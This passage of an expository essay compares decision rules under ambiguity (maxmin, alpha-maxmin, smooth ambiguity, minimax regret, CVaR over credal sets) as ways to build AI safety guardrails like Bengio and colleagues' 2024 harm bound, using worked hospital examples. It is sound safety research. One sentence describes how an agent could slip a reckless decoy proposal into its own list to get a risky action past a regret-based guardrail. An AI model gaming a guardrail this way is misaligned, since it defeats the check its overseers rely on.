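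Which set to use depends on the decision. Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a decision maker needs in a judgment before relying on it. For example, a regional governor may accept an estimate that fumes from a proposed factory have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching nearby maize fields, and approve the factory. The next proposal is to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The wind is as likely to carry pollen to the fields as it was to carry fumes, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times as large. The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

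Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that between 1 and 10,000 of them are red and the rest blue, and advisers estimate that at most ten are red. If the governor values money linearly, two bets compare as follows:

| Bet | If blue | If red | Value with 10,000 red balls | Value with 10 red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |
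| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |

Someone who applies the maxmin rule to one fixed set must accept both bets or refuse both, since the small bet is the large one divided by a thousand. Hill thinks it is reasonable to trust the advisers for the small bet but not for the large one. Choosing this way violates certainty independence, and Hill replaces that axiom with a weaker version that accounts for the stakes.

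A guardrail with a fixed set and a fixed cutoff has the same limitation. C depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so it is the same for a change at one clinic as for a change to a national health network that has a thousand times the benefit and a thousand times the possible harm. If the models are equally uncertain in both cases, the harm bound is also the same. Under Hill's rule, the set would be larger for the national network, and the bound would usually be higher.

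The idea can be applied to climate science, because its reports grade confidence separately from probability. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the official assessment that, if carbon dioxide doubled, eventual warming is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely to be below 5°C (medium confidence). "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. A policy maker who accepts medium confidence can therefore put the chance of more than 5°C at no more than 10 percent. One who requires high confidence can use only the first judgment, which puts that chance at no more than about a third.

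Hill keeps a person's confidence ranking fixed and lets the stakes change only the level of confidence the person demands. Hill offers this as an answer to the possible objection that beliefs should not depend on what people stand to lose. Measuring the stakes is a harder problem for a guardrail, because Hill's main model measures an act's stakes by its worst possible consequence, however unlikely. The 2024 guardrail counts harm as all or nothing, so every action that might do harm has the same worst consequence and would have the same stakes. A designer would have to grade harms by severity before using Hill's rule.

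### How well a model predicted the data

None of these approaches explains how evidence should remove a model from the set. One answer is to test each model by its likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the data that actually came in. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, keeps a distribution $P$ after an event $A$ if

$$P(A) \ge \rho \max_{Q \in \mathcal{P}} Q(A)$$

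and then applies Bayes' rule to each distribution that passes. With $\rho = 0$ everything passes, and with $\rho = 1$ only the distributions that predicted $A$ best survive. Kovach gives the example of an investor named Kate with three economic advisers. They gave probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 to the event that the economy would not grow, and Kate then learns that it has not. At $\rho = 0$ she continues to give the adviser who did worst an equal say. At $\rho = 1$ she ignores one who did almost as well as the best. With $\rho$ at one half she drops only the worst.

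Two axioms distinguish this rule from others. Suppose Kate can either take a safe option in every case, or take an investment if $A$ happens and the safe option otherwise. Under the first axiom, if she prefers the plan with the investment, she must still prefer the investment to the safe option once $A$ has happened. Under the second, if she keeps a distribution, she must also keep any distribution that gave $A$ a higher probability. The axioms do not determine $\rho$, which may even differ from event to event. Hill (2022) develops a way of updating confidence rankings that, according to Kovach, includes this rule as a special case.

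Later data may justify restoring a model that was removed early. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.05 and the first month's data are 25 times as likely under model 1 as under model 4, while the second month's are five times as likely under model 4. Testing month by month removes model 4 after the first month. Over both months together, its likelihood is a fifth of model 1's, which is enough to pass. Kovach shows that the order of the news can affect the final set unless $\rho$ is 0. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) uses a similar rule with one constant cutoff, but avoids this problem by testing every theory against the whole history each time, so that discarded theories can return. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they have no axioms for this part of their model and defend it as a plausible account of how people think.

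Mixtures of models made no difference to the harm bound once the set was fixed, but they can change it if they are added before the models are tested. Suppose the hospital's four models started with equal prior weights, so their likelihoods are proportional to their posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. At $\rho = 0.1$, testing only the four models removes model 4, and the bound is 5 percent. But Kovach's sets are convex, so they also include mixtures. A mixture that started with about 95 percent of its weight on model 4 and the rest on model 1 just passes the test. After updating, it gives model 4 a weight of about 47 percent, and its probability of harm is 19 percent. A designer therefore has to decide whether to test the models before or after adding mixtures.

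Epstein and Schneider also show why the set may never shrink to a single distribution. In one of their examples, a coin toss determines the color of one permanent ball in an urn. Before every draw, a new person fills the rest of the urn with four black or white balls, at least one of each color. You can gradually learn the color of the permanent ball. But if you are sure that it is black, the next urn may still hold two, three or four black balls, so the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. More data can also temporarily widen the range of opinions about the permanent ball, because a longer history can be explained in more ways. In their simulation with a cutoff of 0.001, the range widened between the fifth draw and the twentieth.

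In their model, ambiguity disappears if the urn never changes. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes a different plausibility test, under which ambiguity can persist even then, to explain experiments where people kept violating the sure-thing principle. The changing urn is the relevant case for guardrails, since attackers and software updates alter a hospital's network from week to week. The theories in the 2024 proposal can describe such changes, but each theory must assign them definite probabilities.

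Likelihood tests need no prior weights on the models, which seems attractive to anyone who distrusts those weights. But without a prior, the tests are open to contrived models. For any data, someone can write a model that predicted exactly those data and also predicts that the next action will cause a disaster. No model has a higher likelihood, so this one passes at any $\rho$, and the guardrail blocks everything. Excluding it requires judging it implausible from the start, which is the judgment a prior expresses.

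### Posterior weight

Bengio and colleagues choose the plausible models by posterior weight, which takes the prior into account. Michael Cohen, one of Bengio's co-authors, and Marcus Hutter used a similar method in a 2020 paper. Their pessimistic agent keeps the world models with the most posterior weight and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward over those models is highest. It can also defer to a human mentor. The 2024 guardrail only checks actions that another system chooses.

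To construct the plausible set, list the models from the highest posterior weight to the lowest, $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$, breaking ties arbitrarily. Keep the $n$th model if

$$w_n \ge \kappa\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)$$

so that each model needs at least a fraction κ of the total weight down to and including itself. Further down the list, the weights fall while the running total grows, so once one model fails, all the later ones fail too. In the hospital example, where C is 0.02, the rule gives these results:

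| Model | Posterior weight | Running total | Weight ÷ total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.072 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.4 |

| κ | Models kept | Harm bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 and 2 | 0.004 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 1 to 3 | 0.05 | Block |
| 0.02 | All four | 0.4 | Block |

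As κ falls, each set contains the one before it, so the sets form a confidence ranking in Hill's sense. A designer who accepts Hill's maxim could set κ to 0.1 for a printer and 0.02 for the intensive care unit. The 2024 proposal instead uses one κ for every action.

The set is always finite, because each new member raises the running total by a factor of at least $1/(1-\kappa)$ and the total cannot exceed 1. If the leading model has weight 0.6 and κ is 0.05, the set can hold at most ten models. If κ is 0.00005, it can hold about ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

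Prior weights make this rule disagree with a likelihood test. Suppose models 1 to 3 started with equal weights and model 4 with a twentieth as much as each. Model 4 then predicted the data as well as model 1 and more than eight times as well as model 3. With κ at 0.05, the posterior rule keeps model 3 and drops model 4, while a likelihood test with $\rho$ at 0.2 does the opposite. If the low prior reflects good reasons to think the hardware is sound, the posterior rule is right to use it. If model 4 got a low prior only because it was awkward to write down, the rule wrongly excludes a possible hardware fault.

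At κ = 0.1, the harm bound is below the posterior average of 0.0173, and the gap can be much larger when many models with little posterior weight predict harm. Suppose one model has half the posterior weight and assigns harm a probability of 0.001, while a hundred others each have a weight of 0.005 and assign harm a probability of 0.4, each describing a different way for the hardware to fail. The average probability of harm is about 0.2. But the second-ranked model's weight is only about 1 percent of the running total, so at κ = 0.05 the rule keeps only the first model, and the harm bound is 0.001.

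The bound therefore depends on how finely the designer divides the models. If ten slightly different versions of model 4 share its weight of 0.03, none of them passes even at κ = 0.02, and the bound drops from 40 percent to 5 percent without any new evidence. The average stays the same. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee that the bound is rarely too low accounts for this by requiring a lower κ when the true theory has a smaller prior weight. A designer who adds models without lowering κ loses the guarantee.

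A simple fix is to block an action whenever the harm bound or the posterior average exceeds C. This guardrail would be at least as cautious as averaging for every value of κ.

### The bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated bandit, a game modeled on a slot machine. At each step, an agent picks one of ten actions and receives a random reward. Each action has ten features, each present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts out considering them equally likely. It learns from the rewards and favors actions that it expects to yield high rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but if a reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. High rewards are therefore both attractive and dangerous, which imitates cases where profit conflicts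 with safety.

The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of C:

- One used the harm bound, with various values of κ.
- One used the posterior average.
- One used the forecast of a single theory, the one for which posterior weight times predicted harm was highest.
- One cheated by using the true probability of harm.

Averaging led to no explosions when C was small and to frequent ones when C was larger. The harm bound takes the worst case over a trimmed set, and its results depended strongly on κ. With κ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With κ close to 0, it rejected almost every action, and both explosions and rewards were low; the single-theory guardrail was about as conservative. At intermediate values of κ, the harm bound performed much like the average, "sometimes with lower reward and higher deaths, and sometimes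 the opposite".

The definition of the set helps to explain this. Before the first reward, all 1,024 lists have equal weight, so the $n$th one has $1/n$ of the running total and passes only if $n$ is at most $1/\kappa$. At κ = 0.1, the guardrail starts with ten of the 1,024 lists, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking order. The maximum over those ten may easily miss a danger that many of the others predict. In a separate check of actions with a true harm probability of 50 percent, the bound was usually too low when κ was large. It was too high mainly for safer actions, where overestimating the risk does not protect anyone.

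The guarantee is not useful at these settings because the true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024. A bound that holds with 95 percent probability requires κ to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing once κ reaches about 0.001.

This experiment also favors averaging, because the simulation draws the hidden list just as the agent's prior assumes. The posterior weights are then as reliable as the odds set by the tickets in one of Halevy's boxes, so the agent faces risk but no ambiguity. People defend worst-case rules for situations where the prior may be wrong. Testing that defense would require giving the guardrail a mistaken prior, which Bengio and colleagues did not do.

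### Excluding with a prior but not averaging with it

The guardrail uses the posterior weights to exclude model 4, and then treats models 1 and 3 alike, although one has more than eight times the weight of the other. This looks inconsistent, but it does not violate the maxmin axioms, and having both a single prior and a set is not a contradiction. The person in Suleymanov's urn example has both, but uses them the other way around, acting on one prior at a time and consulting the set only when news arrives.

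If the reason for not averaging is that the weights are unreliable, the guardrail should not depend on small differences between them, but near the cutoff it does. Suppose model 4's prior should have been twice as high. At κ = 0.05, correcting it would return the model to the set and raise the harm bound from 5 to 40 percent, while the posterior average would rise only from 1.7 to 2.8 percent. In this case, the bound is more sensitive to the prior than the average is.

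Someone who doubts the prior could instead start with a set of priors, as Epstein and Schneider do, and average the models under each. Suppose the hospital considers every prior in which each model's weight is between half and twice the original, before rescaling the weights to sum to one. The highest average probability of harm is then 4.9 percent. If the weights could be wrong by a factor of five, it is about 18 percent. These figures can't fall below the original average, because the original prior is in the set, and dividing model 4 into ten versions does not change them. With C at 2 percent, the hospital would allow the change only if it trusted each weight to within about 10 percent. The designer still has to make a judgment, but it is directly about how wrong the prior might be.

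The best defense of the 2024 rule is that it requires less of the prior than averaging does. The average is a good estimate only if the weights on all the important models are sensible. The rule's guarantee requires only that the true theory's weight be high enough, however badly the prior divides the rest. It is coherent to trust a prior to give the true theory enough weight without trusting its other weights. But this defense works only if κ is low enough for the guarantee to apply. If the hospital wants the bound to hold with 95 percent probability, a κ of 0.05 is always too high, because the true theory would need a prior weight above 1.

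## Rules between the average and the worst case

If the hospital lowers κ far enough for the guarantee to hold, model 4 returns to the set and the harm bound is 40 percent, while the posterior average is 1.7 percent. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that can give answers between such extremes. Most of these rules drop or weaken one of the maxmin axioms and keep the rest.

The rules rank acts by utility. In the hospital example, each rule also gives a single figure for the probability of harm, and the change passes if that figure is at most the harm cutoff C of 0.02.

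### Giving the best case some weight

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people weigh an option's worst case against its best. In the modern version, called alpha-maxmin, the value of an act is

$$\alpha \min_{P\in\mathcal P} E_P[u(f)] + (1-\alpha)\max_{P\in\mathcal P} E_P[u(f)]$$

The pessimism weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 this is the maxmin rule, and at 0 only the best case counts. Over the first three models, the probability of harm ranges from 0.001 to 0.05, so a weight of 0.7 gives

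$$0.7(0.05) + 0.3(0.001) = 0.0353$$

and the change does not pass. It passes only if α is at most about 0.39. With model 4 in the set, α would have to be below 0.05.

Uncertainty aversion is the axiom this rule violates. Suppose action A has a 10 percent chance of harm under models 2 and 3 and none under model 1, while action B has a 10 percent chance under models 1 and 3 and none under model 2. At α = 0.7, each action counts as a 7 percent risk. A coin toss between them has a 5 percent chance of harm under models 1 and 2 and 10 percent under model 3, which counts as 8.5 percent. Someone who follows this rule would therefore prefer either action to the coin toss, even though they give the worst case more weight than the best.

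In 2004, Paolo Ghirardato, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci studied everyone who satisfies the other five axioms. In their general formula, the pessimism weight can differ from one act to another. *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2019) describes the same people with a collection of sets instead of a single set. The person finds the worst case within each set and uses the highest of these values. For example, two teams of engineers might each have their own plausible set, and the hospital might block a change only if both teams' harm bounds are above C. A fixed α is more restrictive. It cannot represent the people, found in some experiments, who avoid unknown odds on unfamiliar subjects but seek them out on familiar ones.

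Several combinations of the pessimism weight and the set may fit the same choices, so a person's choices may not separate attitude, which the weight appears to measure, from ignorance, which the set appears to measure. Suppose two engineers consider only models 1 and 3. The first allows every possible weighting of the two models and sets α at 0.7. The second gives model 3 a weight between 30 and 70 percent and always takes the worst case. Both end up giving a weight of 70 percent to whichever model makes an action more dangerous. They get the same figure for the hospital's change, 0.0353, and would make the same choices.

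New data can lead the two engineers to different figures. Suppose the next month's data are ten times as likely under model 1 as under model 3, and both engineers apply Bayes' rule to every weighting in their sets. The second engineer's highest weight on model 3 drops from 70 to 19 percent, the figure for harm drops to about 0.010, and the change passes. The first engineer's set still contains every weighting, so the first figure stays at 0.0353. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, give a similar example and work out which combinations of set and weight α lead to the same choices. When α is above one half, a lower α always goes with a larger set.

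Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, shows that the weights that fit a person's choices form an interval. In Hartmann's example with three states, the set is a ball around a central distribution, and a weight of 5/8 with a radius of 1/4 leads to the same choices as a weight of 1 with a radius of 1/16. But sometimes only one combination of set and weight fits, as would happen if the first engineer allowed every weighting of three models instead of two.

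Hartmann also gave the first axioms for alpha-maxmin with an arbitrary set, but they require fixing α in advance and do not cover α = 1/2. Others obtain a unique set and weight by asking for more information about the person. Brian Hill's *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) uses acts whose results can be sets of lotteries. Frick and colleagues (2020) add a second ranking that contains only the comparisons a person finds uncontroversial, as Gilboa and colleagues did for the maxmin rule. Their main axiom is that the person prefers one act to another if it is more secure and has more potential.

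Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, start from a ranking in which an act is better only if both its worst case and its best case are better. Over the first three models, allowing the change has a higher best case (0.95 against 0) but a lower worst case (−1.5 against 0), so this ranking does not settle the choice. Extending the ranking to every pair of acts, while keeping the axioms other than uncertainty aversion, leads to alpha-maxmin with a unique weight.

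A designer who specifies a guardrail's set and weight does not need to infer them. If the designer instead tries to learn both from the decisions of experienced engineers, the guardrail may match all their past decisions with the wrong combination of set and weight, then differ from what the engineers would decide when new data arrive.

### Counting models by how plausible they are

Alpha-maxmin still requires a decision about which models belong in the set. The smooth ambiguity rule, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, can use every model together with its posterior weight $w_m$. It applies a curved function φ to each model's expected utility before averaging:

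$$\sum_m w_m\,\phi\big(EU_m(f)\big)$$

If φ is a straight line, the result is the same as with the posterior average. If φ rises less and less steeply, pessimistic models count for more than their weight. With an exponential φ, the figure for the probability of harm is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\,\ln \sum_m w_m\, e^{\theta p_m}$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of harm under model $m$ and θ measures aversion to ambiguity. The four models give these results:

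| θ | Figure for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.0173 | Allow |
| 1 | 0.0199 | Allow |
| 10 | 0.098 | Block |
| 100 | 0.365 | Block |
| No limit | 0.4 | Block |

The verdict changes at a θ of about 1.02. As θ grows, the figure approaches the harm probability of the worst model with any weight, rather than that of the worst model in a trimmed set. At moderate values of θ, however, a model with very little weight has little influence. Adding a contrived model that predicts certain harm, with a weight of one in a million, raises the figure only from 0.098 to 0.099 at θ = 10, but from 0.23 to 0.32 at θ = 20.

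The smooth rule avoids two faults of the harm bound. It never gives a figure below the posterior average, and splitting model 4 into ten versions that share its weight does not change the result, because the ten terms add up to the original term.

As with Halevy's boxes, refusing to average would be a mistake if the weights were fully reliable. So a θ above 0 makes sense only as an allowance for weights one does not fully trust, although the formula still uses them as given.

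Unlike the maxmin rule, the exponential version also responds to the size of the stakes. The benefit and possible harm for the national health network are both a thousand times those at one clinic, so θ is also a thousand times as large if φ stays the same. A designer with θ = 1 for the clinic gets 0.0199 there and allows the change, but gets 0.396 for the national network and blocks it. Like Hill's rule, the exponential version does not satisfy certainty independence.

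Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006, weaken the same axiom. Mixing the same known risk into two acts may change which is better if the proportion changes, but not if only the known risk does. The person considers every distribution $Q$ over the models but adds a penalty $c(Q)$ to its expected utility:

$$\min_Q \big\{ E_Q[u(f)] + c(Q) \big\}$$

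A distribution with a higher penalty is less likely to determine the minimum. Bariletto and colleagues point out that the maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero for distributions inside a set and infinite for those outside it. With finite penalties, an implausible model can still block an action if it predicts enough harm. If penalties are measured in probability of harm, model 3 would need a penalty of at least 0.03 to stop blocking the hospital's change, and model 4 would need at least 0.38.

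To choose the penalties, the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent start from a single reference distribution and penalize other distributions in proportion to their relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They developed this approach, known as multiplier preferences, for policy makers whose model of the economy is only an approximation.

With the posterior as the reference distribution, multiplier preferences give exactly the same figures as the exponential smooth rule. Under these preferences, an imagined adversary can shift weight between the models but incurs a penalty for doing so. At θ = 10, the adversary raises the weight of model 4 from 3 to 61 percent, which brings the average probability of harm to 24.8 percent. Subtracting the penalty of 15 percentage points leaves 9.8 percent. A designer could instead let the adversary shift weight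 without penalty up to a fixed distance, which gives the maxmin rule with a set centered on the posterior.

### Regret

In a 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases and suggested considering regret. An act's regret under a model is the difference between its expected utility and that of the best available act under the same model. The minimax regret rule selects the act whose highest regret is lowest:

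$$\min_f \max_m \Big[\max_g EU_m(g) - EU_m(f)\Big]$$

For the first three models, the regrets are:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the change | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Block the change | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 |

The rule blocks the change. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives a shortcut for a similar problem, in which a doctor chooses between monitoring a patient and treating a disease the patient may not have. The doctor compares the midpoint of the possible probabilities of illness with the treatment threshold. In the hospital example, the midpoint is 0.0255, above 0.02. Alpha-maxmin with a weight of one half also gives 0.0255.

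If model 3's estimate of the chance of harm were 3 percent instead of 5, the midpoint would be 0.0155. Minimax regret would then allow the change, while the maxmin rule would still block it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

Harm that no option can prevent does not add to regret. Suppose the hospital adds a model under which the network is certain to fail with or without the change. Both options now have a lowest expected utility of −49, so the maxmin rule ranks them equally. Under the new model both options have zero regret, because neither does better than the other, so the other three models still determine the choice based on regret.

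A more serious drawback for a guardrail is that the ranking of two acts can depend on a third. Suppose the agent also proposes a larger change worth 3 if it does no harm. Models 1 and 2 consider it harmless, but model 3 gives it a 25 percent chance of harm. Its expected utility is then 3, 3 and −10 under the three models, and the regrets become:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
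| Allow the original change | 2.05 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Block both changes | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Allow the larger change | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The hospital would now allow the original change. The maxmin axioms assume one fixed ranking of all acts, which minimax regret does not have. An agent that writes its own list of proposals could exploit this by adding a reckless proposal it does not expect to carry out.

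The result also changes if the hospital can randomize. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that a random choice may be optimal under minimax regret when it is unclear which option is better. The hospital would make the change with about 39 percent probability, which lowers the highest regret from 0.95 to 0.58.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for minimax regret for two decades. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, repeat the main argument that an act's highest regret measures how far it could be from the best available act. They think intelligence matters for deciding which possibilities are realistic, and do not consider minimax regret a more intelligent rule than averaging or maxmin. In their example, from polling in May 2024, 54.4 percent of respondents favored Donald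 Trump, but fewer than 1.4 percent of the people pollsters contacted had responded. Without any assumption about those who did not respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent, and more polling with the same response rate would not have narrowed that range. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems based on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions to narrow it.

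That argument suggests that the set of probabilities can matter more than the decision rule. If the evidence showed only that a proposed action's probability of harm was between 0.7 and 99.4 percent, maxmin and minimax regret would both block the action at any cutoff below one half. The argument concerns missing data, though, so it does not show that a guardrail should use regret.

Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each possibility a degree of membership in the set, between 0 and 1, instead of counting it as either in or out. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not sum to one. A person multiplies each regret by the model's degree of membership before finding the highest. If model 1 has full membership, model 3 is enough to block the hospital's change only if its membership is above about 0.63. For model 4, any membership above 0.05 is enough, because allowing the change has a regret of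 19 under that model. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives an earlier rule of this kind, with its own axioms.

The same weighting works less well with the maxmin rule. When all utilities are positive, multiplying one by a membership of zero makes it the lowest, so a model that everyone considers impossible determines the worst case and every option ties. Dominitz and Manski prove that weighted regret never has this fault. They also prove that if someone using weighted regret already chooses the act that is best under some model, raising that model's membership cannot make them switch to another act. Under weighted maxmin, raising the membership can cause such a switch.

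They also allow for a state labeled "none of the above", which matters for guardrails because the harm bound's guarantee assumes that one of the theories is true. Suppose the hospital fully accepts models 1 and 2, which favor the change, and drops the other two. It thinks that if no model is right, blocking could turn out better by as much as 49, and allowing could turn out better by at most 1. Under minimax regret, the hospital then blocks the change once the extra state's membership reaches about 0.02. The hospital has to make up both the membership and these two limits, but the example shows that a little doubt about the list of models can change the decision.

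AI safety researchers also apply regret to training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a training rule that favors the policy with the lowest expected regret when an adversary chooses the mix of training levels. The aim is to keep a system from learning a goal that only resembles the intended one.

### When everyone agrees on the odds

Suppose all four models gave the hospital's change a 1.5 percent chance of harm. Every rule so far would then give 0.015 and allow the change, whatever the pessimism weight or the value of θ. Laeven and Stadje (2026) point out in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that the maxmin rule, variational preferences and multiplier preferences all reduce to expected utility when the probabilities are known. These rules guard against uncertainty about which model is right, but they may still accept a rare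 and severe loss whose probability is known.

Defenders of expected utility would not count this as a fault. If a utility of −49 correctly expresses how bad the harm is, a 1.5 percent chance of it is worth taking. But engineers often train AI systems on rewards that nobody has carefully checked against what people value, and these rewards may not reflect how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary failure.

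Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, add risk aversion to the maxmin rule. They use conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. With a known 1.5 percent chance of harm and τ at 5 percent, harm occurs in 30 percent of the worst cases. The average utility in those cases is

$$0.3(-49) + 0.7(1) = -14$$

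so blocking the change is better. When an action can only succeed or do one fixed harm, this is equivalent to multiplying the cutoff C by τ, which lowers it from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. A guardrail that treats harm as all or nothing therefore gains nothing from the new measure that it could not get from a lower C. The measure is useful when harms vary in severity.

Löhr and colleagues' method has two parts. For each new case, their predictor looks for similar cases in its training data and keeps every distribution that explains those cases nearly as well as the best one does. If there are few similar cases, the credal set is large. The decision rule then minimizes the worst expected excess loss over this set $\mathcal Q$:

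$$\min_a \max_{q\in\mathcal Q} E_q\big[\max(\ell(a,Y)-v,\,0)\big]$$

Here $\ell(a,Y)$ is the loss from choosing $a$ when the outcome is $Y$. Only the part of a loss above the threshold $v$ counts, and $v$ is set so that about a fraction τ of losses exceed it. The rule reduces to ordinary maxmin when τ = 1, and to ordinary risk aversion when the set contains a single distribution.

They tested the method in a simulated driving task with a short route across three dangerous squares and a longer, safe detour. The short route has the higher expected reward, but about 27 percent of drives on it end in a crash, because each dangerous square carries a roughly 10 percent chance of one. The agents had to plan from records with many observations of the safe squares and sometimes only a few of the dangerous ones.

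| Agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| Maximized estimated expected reward | Always took the short route |
| Minimized conditional value-at-risk with a single estimate | Took the short route while the records were too thin to show the danger |
| Minimized conditional value-at-risk over a credal set | Always took the detour and never crashed |

The second agent failed because it estimated the danger as zero until the records contained a crash. If the chance of a crash is 10 percent per crossing, ten observations of a square have about a 35 percent chance of including no crashes. The credal set allows for this, and comparing the second and third agents shows what the set adds to risk aversion. The experiment does not directly show what risk aversion adds to the set, because no agent had a credal set without risk aversion. With plentiful data, such an agent's set would shrink toward the true crash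 probability, and the agent would take the short route for the higher expected reward.

Löhr and colleagues also trained an image classifier on tissue samples and tested it on images with increasing levels of corruption. Their method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on the average of the worst 1, 5 and 20 percent of losses. It had a slightly higher average loss when the images were nearly clean and a lower one when corruption was severe. Another test measured how well the predictor separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on four sets of unfamiliar images, slightly above every other credal method they tried.

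The probabilities this method produces are deliberately cautious, so they are not accurate estimates of the true ones. In one of the paper's examples, the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80 and 20 percent, and the risk-averse prediction is 61 and 39 percent. That is useful for someone who acts directly on the prediction, but a guardrail that compared the 39 percent with an already cautious cutoff would count the same caution twice.

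Laeven and Stadje give axioms for combining the two kinds of caution. They keep a penalty for implausible distributions and also let people give extra weight to the worst outcomes when the probabilities are known. Their version of uncertainty aversion concerns dividing a stake between two prospects, as the hospital might divide its servers between two changes, rather than tossing a coin to choose between them.

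### What a designer would choose

If a designer has a set of models but no weights worth using, alpha-maxmin and minimax regret are the simplest options. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses alpha-maxmin because the smooth rule needs a prior over the set and variational preferences need a penalty function. If the designer has weights that are roughly right, the smooth rule makes better use of them. The table shows how the figure for the hospital's change shifts when model 4's prior doubles and when someone adds the contrived model with a weight of one in a million. The three rules that need a set use κ = 0.05.

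| Rule | Original | Model 4's prior doubled | Contrived model added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 1.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Harm bound | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7 | 3.5% | 28% | 3.5% |
| Minimax regret (midpoint) | 2.6% | 20% | 2.6% |
| Smooth rule, θ = 10 | 9.8% | 14.3% | 9.9% |

Alpha-maxmin and minimax regret are less extreme than the harm bound, but they jump at the same point because the same cutoff determines whether model 4 is included. A designer who wants to avoid these jumps has to change how the models enter the calculation, because adding optimism alone does not remove them.

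The intermediate rules also lose most of Bengio and colleagues' guarantee. If model 3 is true, the probability of harm is 5 percent, but alpha-maxmin gives 3.5 percent. The smooth rule keeps a weaker guarantee. Its sum is never smaller than the true model's term, so the true probability of harm exceeds the rule's figure by at most $\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, where $w$ is the true model's posterior weight. If the true model had a prior weight of one in a thousand and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, $w$ is very likely to stay above 0.00005. The rule could then understate the probability of harm by up to 99 percentage points at θ = 10 and up to 1 point at θ = 1,000, where it is nearly as pessimistic as taking the worst of all the models.

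Minimax regret suits decisions where blocking can also do harm, as long as someone other than the agent draws up the list of options. With two options, the rule only requires calculating a midpoint, but it can be difficult to compute for harder problems. According to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025), researchers know the exact rule in very few of the cases where a policy maker must choose using sample data, and the paper offers a way to approximate it.

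## Is worst-case choice incoherent at a single time?

Critics of the maxmin rule think it leads to foolish choices even though it follows from plausible axioms, and some of them blame the set of distributions itself.

### Turning down a sure gain

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If someone asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, it seems more honest to give a range, such as 10 to 80 percent, than any single number. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still have a single probability, because nobody has a good account of how people whose probabilities are ranges should choose.

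Suppose you give a claim H a probability of between 10 and 80 percent, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

You know that both offers are coming, you will learn nothing about H between them, and you value money linearly. The argument is then:

1. No rational person would reject both bets, because accepting both is certain to pay $5.
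2. Someone who gives H a single probability $x$ has no reason to reject both. Bet A has an expected value of $15 - 25x$, which is positive when $x$ is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of $25x - 10$, which is positive when $x$ is above 0.4. Every $x$ meets at least one of these conditions.
3. Someone who gives H a range of probabilities may reject both.

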